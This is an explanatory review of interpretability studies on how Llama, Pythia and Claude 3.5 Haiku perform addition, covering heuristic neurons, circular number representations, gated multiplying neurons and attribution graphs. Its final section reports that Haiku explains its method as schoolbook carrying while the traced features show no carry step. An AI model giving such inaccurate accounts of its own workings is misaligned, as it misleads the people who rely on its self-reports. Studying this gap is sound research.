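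The result is strong evidence that the labels are informative, since they let the researchers predict which neurons a particular sum depends on. But many of the rules refer to the answer. A neuron is labelled "ends in 5" partly because it raises the logits of numbers such as 95, so switching it off will lower the logit of 95 however the model computed the neuron's activation. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the last step, where neurons raise the logits of answers, than about the steps before it.

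### Why some answers are wrong

Llama-3-8B gets about 5% of the prompts wrong. Nikankin's group considered whether this happens because too few rule neurons apply to those prompts or because the neurons that do apply give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The first explanation failed, because on average the wrong answers had more matching neurons than the right ones. To test the second explanation, they multiplied each rule neuron's activation by its score for the right answer and summed the results. The total was slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong. They concluded that the model fails mainly because its rule neurons promote the right answer too weakly.

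This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The difference is small, the sample is only 100 prompts, and the measure covers only the right answer. Llama answers 94 instead of 95 when 94 has the higher logit, which can happen even if the neurons support 95 strongly. The total for the right answer doesn't show why one wrong answer beats another.

### Rules during training

The developers of Pythia published copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could check when the rules appear. The researchers examined 13 copies, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. Some of the final model's rule neurons already had the same rule at step 23,000, and the share grew with each later copy.

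Earlier copies also contained rule neurons that later lost their role. To see how much these mattered, the researchers measured each copy's faithfulness with all its rule neurons, then with only those that still had their rule in the final model. On average, the lasting neurons accounted for 79% of the rule neurons' total effect, so the rules that disappeared had contributed relatively little.

They also repeated the ablation by prompt on every copy, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Switching off 25 matching neurons in each layer, which brings the final model's accuracy close to zero, had the same effect on every earlier copy. If Pythia had first used a separate method, such as a stored table, the early copies should still have got some answers right. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained did switch from memorising its training sums to adding on circles. Pythia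 shows no such change after step 23,000, but the study did not cover the first sixth of training, when one could have happened. The ablation would also miss an earlier method that used the same late neurons to produce its answers. Pythia also adds poorly, so its history may not be typical of models that add well.

Relying on rule neurons doesn't seem to prevent high accuracy, at least for numbers up to 300. The ablation by prompt had an especially strong effect on Llama-3-70B, yet that model gets 97% of additions and 99% of subtractions and multiplications right. These results, from Nikankin and colleagues, offer little support for their suggestion that models may settle on simple rules early and then reinforce them, and that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture.

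### Neither an algorithm nor memorization?

In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues write that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The evidence against memorization is good if the word means storing a table of sums. Neurons that respond to a whole range or remainder each contribute to thousands of sums, and removing one rule damages many sums a little. But the paper calls the rules themselves memorized, so it places the method between an algorithm and a table.

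An earlier example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves played so far. In 2024, researchers found that it seems to work out the position with many local rules. One of its neurons responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's piece". The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Nikankin and colleagues consider their own result more surprising, because rules can cover every case in a board game but no rule is likely to work for all sums. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because Llama can give only answers up to 999 in one token, so rules can in principle cover all of those sums too. A rule like "ends in 5" also applies to numbers of any size.

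The claim that there is no algorithm is harder to defend. A label such as "the sum ends in 5" gives the result of a calculation but not the steps. The neuron must somehow respond to 36 and 59 in the same way as to 41 and 54, which is already a large part of adding. Ranges are fairly easy for Llama's neurons, which multiply two readings. If one reading is a+b−90 and the other is 100−(a+b), their product is 25 for 36+59 and is negative for every sum below 90 or above 100. Last digits are harder, because readings that rise in a straight line don't repeat every ten numbers. A neuron could pick out last digits if it received a wave of period 10 in a+b, as it would under the rotation account. It would then get the label "ends in 5" while working as the last stage of an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues, for example, sort addition neurons in one Llama layer by their period.

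The small networks described earlier show that neurons can look like unrelated rules and still carry out an exact method together. Labelling the eight neurons in the circle example one at a time would produce a set of imprecise rules about last digits. Identifying the integral that the layer approximates requires comparing the neurons' phases.

One could test the rules as an explanation by replacing each neuron's activation with what its rule predicts and checking whether the model still adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of test with their formula for the neurons' inputs and kept roughly 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues don't report such a test for their rules. Their experiments show that neurons with certain labels matter for certain sums, but not how much of the neurons' behaviour the labels capture.

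They also contrast Llama's mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm. But mistakes don't rule out an algorithm, because a network can run one imprecisely, as GPT-J may do when its answers are off by exactly 10.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the rules may be fragments of a more orderly process that works digit by digit. They searched several models for neurons whose activations distinguish additions in one digit position, such as 7+1 in the units of 347+231. In Llama-3-8B, they found largely separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds. They then ran 347+231=578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261+512=773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, Llama-3-8B gave exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5%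 for the hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the shares were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

When Baeumel and colleagues plotted the activations of the leading neurons in each group, they saw patterns much like Nikankin's. A neuron that responds to even answers belonged to the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. A neuron that follows a rule such as "the sum leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5" may therefore help compute the last digit. They describe this part of their work as preliminary. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B belonged to a group, because they chose neurons by how well their activations separate digit sums rather than by their effect on the answer. The swaps show that different neurons control different digits to some extent, but not how those neurons compute a digit.

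The digit groups also don't account for carrying, which makes 36+59 harder than 36+52. Baeumel and colleagues found the groups using sums without carries, then tested sums that need one. When they replaced the units group's activations in 347+231 with those from 347+415, where 7+5 carries, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The last digit changed, but the tens digit mostly didn't gain the extra 1. They suggest that the model handles carries separately. A neuron that responds to sums between 90 and 100 doesn't need a separate carry step for 36+59, because it responds to the size of the whole sum.

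## Twenty-eight neurons that add in one layer of Llama

Llama 3.1 8B can usually work out which month comes six months after August. Feucht and colleagues found that it does this by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. The neurons it uses for the addition also help to complete plain sums such as "36+59=". Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model might instead have reached February by going halfway round. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition down to the input weights of single neurons, so their study is also relevant to the disagreement between rotation and partial rules.

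### Calendar questions as sums

The researchers asked Llama questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. Each question gave a starting point and an offset, the number of steps to count forward, of up to two full cycles. For comparison, they also asked it to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97.2% of these sums right.

| Question | All | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
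|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

The model made nearly all its mistakes when the count passed the end of the cycle, as in four months after November. If it rotated around a circle of 12, that sum would be as easy as four months after January. It also did badly when the researchers asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24.

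### Swapping part of a vector

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output, so it can't show where in a vector the model keeps one operand. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one item of information. If $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ the vector from another prompt, the swap gives

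$$h = h_o + R\,R^{\top}(h_c - h_o).$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. There are 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain sums. The swap replaces the vector's components along these directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap produces the expected answer.

If the original prompt is "36+59=" and the other is "21+17=", swapping the directions for the first operand should give 21+59=80, swapping those for the second should give 36+17=53, and swapping those for the result should give 38. The researchers trained each set of directions on 3,584 pairs of prompts and measured how often the swap gave the predicted answer on 512 other pairs.

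At the last position, swapping the operands worked best just before layer 18's feed-forward layer, and swapping the result worked just after it.

| Question | Starting point, before | Offset, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the layer, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This suggests that this one feed-forward layer takes in the two operands and writes out their sum. The evidence is weakest for plain sums like 36+59, where the operands are already hard to separate before the layer, perhaps because earlier layers have begun to combine them.

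Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months or weekdays at the last position, but they couldn't find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared. Layer 18 therefore doesn't seem to work by rotating around that circle.

### Moving sums between questions

The search trains directions to produce a chosen answer, so it might find directions that can change the output but don't normally carry the information. Tests across tasks make this less likely. The researchers took the result from "6+8=" and patched it into questions about months, using directions learned separately for each task. The model should then answer February, whatever the question. At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks, and for months they were about as accurate as the unpatched model.

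They also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into unrelated sums. The model then tended to answer 14 (6 + 8), and the patch never made a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after the patch the model gave different numbers for them. So the vector at layer 18 still holds the sum before any reduction by 12. Even when the model had got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the patch brought out the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Many of the model's calendar mistakes must therefore arise later, when it converts the sum to a month, and the study doesn't analyse that step.

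The patches into sums unexpectedly raised the probability of 114 along with that of 14, and sometimes 114 became the most likely answer. If both answers count as correct, the patches from months succeeded more than 60% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this confusion arises because the model never has to represent hundreds when it counts months. The circles also make the confusion natural, because the periods they found at layer 18 (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100. The numbers 14 and 114 therefore sit at the same place on every circle, as do 95 and 195.

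For weekdays, the patch gave sums that were 4 too high if Monday is 1. Three days after Wednesday should be 6, for example, but the patch gave 10. Llama therefore seems to count Monday as 5. Yet when the researchers set the sum's position on the circles directly, the results fitted best with Saturday as 0, and they say they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be equivalent. If Monday is 5, the days from Saturday to the following Friday are 10 to 16, which have the same positions as 0 to 6 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the only circles the researchers changed for weekdays.

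### Choosing the neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's writing direction $d$ in layer 18 with the directions that hold the result:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the neuron writes only along those directions and 0 if it writes entirely outside them. A random direction would score about 0.06 for a set of 16 directions. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.4 by eye from the distribution of scores, which left 28 neurons for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

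They then switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. The table shows accuracy on plain sums and on calendar questions with offsets of up to one cycle.

| Question | Intact | All others in the layer off | The 28 off | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
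| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

These are large effects for so few neurons. Switching off the other roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer lowers the score on plain sums by only 8 points, so 28 neurons picked at random would probably have made little difference. Reversing the signs does more damage than switching the neurons off, as the circular account predicts. Reversing a position on a circle moves it half a turn, so for 36+59 the period-10 neurons would push the model toward answers that end in 0 instead of 5.

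The neurons also mattered for most rewordings of the calendar questions, but for one wording, about the time of a flight, the rest of the layer mattered at least as much. The intact model got 39.5% of those questions right, compared with 20.3% with only the 28 neurons on in that layer and 23.0% with only the 28 off.

### Neurons that multiply

To add two angles, a network needs products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the operands' angles on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in GPT-J. Llama's neurons are better suited to it because they're gated. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, a gated neuron reads the incoming vector $x$ along two directions, here $g$ for the gate and $u$ for the second reading (the "up" weights), and adds

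$$\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,d, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

to the residual stream. SiLU, also known as Swish, is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. When the gate's reading is clearly positive, the neuron therefore roughly multiplies its two readings.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use these gated layers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies layers that leave out the SiLU and just multiply the two readings, and notes that they do almost as well on language modelling. This suggests that the multiplication provides an important part of gating's benefit.

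A made-up example shows how this could produce a sum. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Suppose each of four neurons multiplies the cosine or sine of the first angle by the cosine or sine of the second, and writes the result as an arrow in the circle's plane.

| Product | Value for 36+59 | Writes towards | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos α cos β | −0.65 | 0° | (−0.65, 0) |
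| sin α sin β | 0.35 | 180° | (−0.35, 0) |
| sin α cos β | −0.48 | 90° | (0, −0.48) |
| cos α sin β | 0.48 | 90° | (0, 0.48) |
| Total | | | (−1, 0) |

The total points to 180°, the position for numbers ending in 5. The neurons compute the four terms of the angle-addition identities, so together they carry out the Clock algorithm on this circle. The SiLU distorts the product from a single gated neuron, but a second neuron with both reading directions reversed cancels the distortion exactly, since $\text{SiLU}(z)-\text{SiLU}(-z)=z$. Eight gated neurons, two for each term, could therefore add perfectly on one circle.

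Feucht and colleagues call a neuron "split" when its gate and up weights each favour one operand over the other by at least 50%. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 Llama neurons met this test. One of them, neuron 8887, has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and an up reading that responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six or eleven. The product of the two is therefore large for sums such as 15+6=21, which also leave a remainder of 1.

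The other neurons are "mixed", meaning that both of their readings depend on both operands. On plain sums like 36+59, all 28 are mixed. A mixed neuron can still produce the needed products, because multiplying two sums gives cross terms. But it also produces terms that depend on one operand alone, which other neurons have to cancel. Feucht and colleagues don't work out this cancellation, so the clearest examples of multiplication come from the calendar questions, and the account of 36+59 is less complete.

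### Arrows on six circles

To connect the neurons with the circles, the researchers trained linear probes to read the cosine and sine of a sum from the last position, for every period up to 150. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and over a broad range of longer periods, from which the researchers kept 50 and 100 because these suit a base-10 number system. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J didn't include periods 20 and 50. On the circle of period 20, 36 is at 288° and 59 is at 342°. These add up to 630°, which is 270° after subtracting a full turn, and 95 is at 270°. On the circle of period 50, 95 is at 324°.

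The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activation rises and falls once each time the sum increases by five also writes into the plane of the period-5 circle. Grouping the neurons by writing direction alone gives the same groups. The planes are nearly perpendicular, so the groups hardly interfere with each other.

Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow in a fixed direction, and its activation sets the arrow's length and can reverse it. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in each of the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to an arrow that points to the place for 22, though no single neuron's arrow has to point there. When the researchers varied the starting hour and kept the offset fixed, the combined arrow of the six period-5 neurons moved around the circle roughly in step with the sum.

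*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such arrows can work without careful arrangement. It considers a small network that adds modulo a prime. Each neuron reads a wave in each operand, with random phases, and writes a wave whose phase is the sum of those two phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a right answer approaches 1, because the neurons' separate errors average out. Llama has only six neurons for period 5, so it can't rely on averaging as much, and the phases of those neurons must fit together better than random ones would.

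The neurons of period 50 and 100 were almost inactive for 18+4 but should matter more for 36+59. The circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 all repeat after 20 steps, so they have the same values at 75, 95 and 115. The selection probably missed some neurons that separate such sums. With only the 28 neurons on in layer 18, most of the new mistakes came when both operands were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded neurons with long periods.

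The group for period 2 contains two neurons. Neuron 10297 is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, as 36 and 59 do. Neuron 1712 responds when two even numbers give an even sum. Within the result directions, the two neurons write in almost the same direction, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so they push in opposite directions. Switching off just these two moved probability from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity, which for 36+59 would be 94 and 96. This is direct evidence that the circle of period 2 separates an answer from its neighbours, as in the worked scores for GPT-J.

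### One neuron, two descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues would probably label neuron 8887 a remainder rule, because it responds to hours and offsets whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. That label fairly describes when the neuron is active, but it leaves out the angle at which the neuron writes and how that angle combines with those of the other period-5 neurons to form a rotation.

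If each remainder needed its own neuron, covering the six periods would take 2+5+10+20+50+100 = 187 neurons. Llama does most of this layer's addition with 28, because a few arrows of varying length can add up to point anywhere on a circle, including places that no single neuron favours.

The two accounts also predict different effects from removing a neuron. Removing a separate rule for "ends in 5" should affect only sums ending in 5. In the invented group of four, removing the neuron for $\cos\alpha\sin\beta$ turns the arrow for 36+59 from 180° to about 205°, which is closer to 6 than to 5, and shifts the arrows for other last digits by different amounts. Nikankin and colleagues found that switching off a rule usually hurt the sums that fit it more than the rest. That fits either account, because a neuron in a group also matters most for the sums where it contributes most. A better test,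 which Feucht and colleagues didn't run, would be to remove one neuron from a group and check whether the wrong answers shift around the circle by the angle expected without its contribution.

The rotation account doesn't fully replace the partial rules. It explains how the model computes a remainder, but a single circle still gives only a partial condition on the answer, such as "ends in 5". The model answers 95 because that number satisfies all of the conditions, as in Nikankin's account. That account also still covers the late-layer neurons that respond to ranges of sums, such as the one for 250 to 259 in layer 31, which nobody has traced to a group of arrows.

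It remains open whether these neurons are better described as rules or as angles within a group. Naganna and colleagues found neurons that matter for sums in symbols, words and code, which fits well with an adding module that is also used for months and hours. But they describe these neurons as rules, and only 54% of them had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. This is less surprising if a neuron's real role is an angle within a group, because its rule label depends on which sums happen to activate it most strongly.

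### The rest of the network

The researchers switched off all but 28 neurons in layer 18 and left every attention head and the feed-forward layers of the other 31 layers working normally. The 86% therefore shows that 28 neurons are nearly enough for this layer's part in addition, not that they can add on their own. Attention heads still have to bring 36 and 59 to the last position, and later layers still have to turn the circles into the token 95. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied every layer from 16 on in the closely related Llama-3-8B, kept 200 neurons in each.

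Attempts to control the answer through the circles also suggest that much of the computation happens outside them. Feucht and colleagues took questions such as "four months after March", whose sum is 7, and moved the vector at layer 18 to the positions for 6 on the circles, so that the model should answer June. This worked on average across all the questions, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. The results were also uneven, with "seven months after January" easy to redirect and "three months after January" mostly not. For plain sums, they tested only operands up to 10, so nobody has steered 36+59 this way. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles.

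An independent researcher, Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, repeated parts of the study with separate code and found the same six periods at layer 18. Enlarging the circles five times instead of ten raised the success rate from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months, though five times is still far from their natural size. When Yudin erased all twelve probe directions at layer 18, accuracy on sums fell only from 92% to 86%. New probes then found the sum in other directions, and this could be repeated for two more rounds. The sum apparently exists in several copies, which would explain why moving one copy requires such a large change.

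Yudin's results for erasing circles aren't fully consistent, though. In a separate test, Yudin trained new probes at each layer and used them to find twelve directions. Removing these at layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%, while removing the earlier twelve had left it at 67%. The write-up doesn't explain the difference. Even after Yudin erased such directions in all eight layers from 15 to 22, the model answered 29% of weekday questions and 44% of month questions correctly, well above the 14% and 8% expected from guessing.

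Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and don't assume that other models add in the same way. Yudin ran preliminary probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, another open model, and found strong circles only for periods 2 and 100. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a circle that tracks the last digit of a whole number may be less useful to them.

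## Addition described with learned sparse features

The 28 neurons in Llama can be described both as rules and as arrows on circles. Another approach explains the model with units other than neurons. Many neurons in a large model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons with units that are easier to label. They used it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and this example, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) develops the example further.

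### Imitating the neurons

The auxiliary network is a cross-layer transcoder. It has a large set of sparse features for each layer, and each feature reads the residual stream along one direction, as a neuron does. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, but a feature can also write to the feed-forward output of every later layer:

$$a^{l}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}),\qquad \hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^{k}.$$

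Here $x^l$ is the vector in the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ approximates the feed-forward layer's true output $y^l$. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat y^{\,l}$ and $y^l$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features that keeps their number small. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a token on average.

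Replacing all the feed-forward layers with features gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention heads. This model makes mistakes, so to study a single prompt the researchers correct it. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and position, and they fix the attention weights and the rescaling of vectors at their values in the original model's run. These corrections guarantee that the output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

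With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. A source $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to a target feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likeliest next tokens and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by a fifth. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

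### Three kinds of feature

To see what each feature does, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99. They included "calc:" because a small 18-layer research model they also studied adds much better with it. Haiku got every sum right, and the 18-layer model got 98.6% right. They drew each feature's activation at "=" as a 100-by-100 picture, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. The picture fully describes when the feature is active for these sums.

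The pictures show three kinds of feature:

- An operand feature depends on one of the two numbers, which gives stripes parallel to a side. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 9, and another when it has to add something near 57.
- A lookup-table feature requires something of both numbers. The one labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit, responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so its picture is a grid of separate points. A rougher one covers a patch of sums, such as something near 36 plus something near 60.
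- A sum feature depends on the total, which gives diagonals. "The sum ends in 5" gives thin diagonals ten steps apart, and "the sum is near 92" gives one broad band.

Operand and sum features resemble neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had labelled in Llama. None of their five rule types covered a pair of last digits, so the lookup-table features were new.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36+59 has a path for the last digit and a path for the rough size. The table follows each of them.

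| Stage | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| At the numbers | ends in 6; ends in 9 | about 30; about 59 |
| Operand feature at "=" | add something ending in 9 | add something near 57 |
| Lookup-table feature | _6 + _9 | near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum feature | ends in 5 | near 92 |

A third path, between these two, has moderate precision. Together, the three paths activate a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and the model answers 95.

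The rough size can be quite imprecise. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 can select the right one from 85, 95 and 105. For example, an estimate of 92 is off by 3 and still selects 95. GPT-J combines its circles of period 10 and 100 in much the same way. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, some exact and some rough. They also found features that waves describe badly, such as one that favours numbers starting with 95 and another that favours "simple" numbers, including small numbers, 360 and multiples of 100.

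### Why there is a table in the middle

Why doesn't Haiku go straight from the two numbers to "the sum ends in 5"? Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument that no single feature could do this. Suppose that all a feature receives is a separate contribution from each operand, so that its input is

$$f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+k$$

with a constant $k$. Then for 36+59 and 41+54, which both make 95,

$$f(36,59)+f(41,54)=f(36,54)+f(41,59).$$

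A single feature can't detect the answer 95 in general if its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two operands. Its inputs for 36+59 and 41+54 have the same total as its inputs for 36+54 and 41+59. If it is active for the first two, which both make 95, it must therefore also be active for 36+54=90 or 41+59=100. A feature can detect that the first operand ends in 6 and the second in 9, because mixing the operands of 36+59 and 46+69 gives 36+69 and 46+59, which also fit. So a first group of features can recognise pairs of last digits, and a second can collect the pairs that give the same result. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and 100 pairs cover every possible sum of last digits.

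The same equation raises a small doubt about the label "_6 + _9". Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature as active for both 6+9 and 9+6. It should then also be active for 6+6 or 9+9, unless one of its inputs already depends on both numbers.

The argument shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but the step needn't be a table. In the small network that adds on a circle, every neuron's input is also just two contributions added together. No neuron there detects a particular sum, yet the layer's combined output tracks the sum. The argument doesn't apply to gated neurons like Llama's, which multiply two readings of their input. Such a neuron can be active for 36+59 and 41+54 but not for sums of 90 or 100, which is the pattern the equation rules out. A cross-layer transcoder trained on Llama would still be subject to the equation, because its features don't multiply.

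### Reversing features inside Haiku

An attribution graph describes the corrected imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of a feature group's activations in Haiku and recorded how later features and the answer changed.

Reversing the "ends in 6" features at 36 weakened the later features on the last-digit path: "_6 + _9", "ends in 5" and the feature for 95. The rough-size features stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9 and the original tens digit. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, where 6+6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The label "near 92" is also inexact, because with an estimate of 92, an answer ending in 8 should be 88, which is closer than 98.

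The researchers also reversed the rough-size features at the two numbers. The later features on that path became less active, while the last-digit path kept working. Reversing "_6 + _9" spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if only the rough size were left. Reversing the feature for 95 spread the answer more widely.

These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, because changing one barely affected the other. They are weaker evidence for the individual connections. Attention stays fixed during the test, so a direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to appear, though the test can still refute the predictions for later features and for the answer. The researchers also chose, for each group, the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They often have to reverse features because setting them to zero changes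 too little, much as Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge Llama's circles tenfold to redirect its answers. This suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

### From a bag to a graph

A graph for 36+59 covers one sum. To cover all of them, Ameisen and colleagues computed connections that don't depend on the prompt. The weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle,$$

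where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. It measures how well what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads. In general these weights are hard to use, because millions of features share one residual stream and many pairs that are never active together still have large weights. For addition, the researchers kept only features that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that favour numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", from "7 + 8" and from similar features. These weights leave out everything that passes through attention, so they cover the calculation at the "=" position but not the copying of 36 and 59 to it.

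Nikankin and colleagues had called their neurons a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues also describe heuristics, but call them a "graph of heuristics" because they build on one another. Operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features of different precision. These then combine into more precise sum features. Many features also promote certain answers directly, as "_6 + _9" does for all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons in Llama whose output made sense only as input to later neurons, and the weights in Haiku show what such connections look like.

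The method in the graph looks up the sum's last digit in a table of 100 pairs of last digits and combines it with a rough estimate of the sum's size. The table is correct for any two whole numbers, so only the size estimate limits the range of numbers the method can add. Since the method can also be stated in a sentence, the graph weakens the contrast that Ameisen and colleagues draw between these heuristics and a coherent procedure.

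The graph still has many parts, though sparse features seem to make them easier to read. The 18-layer model has 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition, about as many as the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues kept for each operation in Llama. The two counts aren't strictly comparable.

### The same table in other text

Addition comes up in ordinary text too, often without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found several kinds of implicit sum in text samples where the "_6 + _9" feature is active. In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature is active just before the end time of a period that runs from minute 6 to minute 45. In a table of costs, the feature is active where 26,880 is followed by 35,820, an increase of 8,940. Presumably it is responding to 26+9 in the thousands.

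The running example also appears in an academic citation. Citations often give a journal's name, volume number and year, in that order. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959+36. Haiku's graph for the last part of the year contains five features that also appear in the plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

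That experiment is stronger evidence than the feature's activity alone, because it shows that Haiku uses the feature in a text where nobody asked for a sum. The pattern fits Llama's use of the same neurons for plain sums and months. An early Haiku feature for numbers ending in 6 also responds to the words "six" and "June". Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation requires addition and how it finds the numbers to add.

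Sometimes the sum is only one step in a longer calculation. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27, the features for 4+5 push directly towards the answer 9. Other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and together they activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. So a lookup-table feature can have two effects of opposite sign on the same prompt, and the context determines which is stronger.

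### Haiku's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to give 36+59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced how Haiku produced 95 in this conversation and found the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as before, with no sign of a carrying step.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text but learns to do arithmetic through the adjustment of its weights, so its description need not match its method. This is plausible, though the model's description isn't entirely wrong, since the "_6 + _9" feature does encode that 6+9 ends in 5. The carry it describes is doubtful, because in the traced account the tens digit comes from the rough size of the whole sum.

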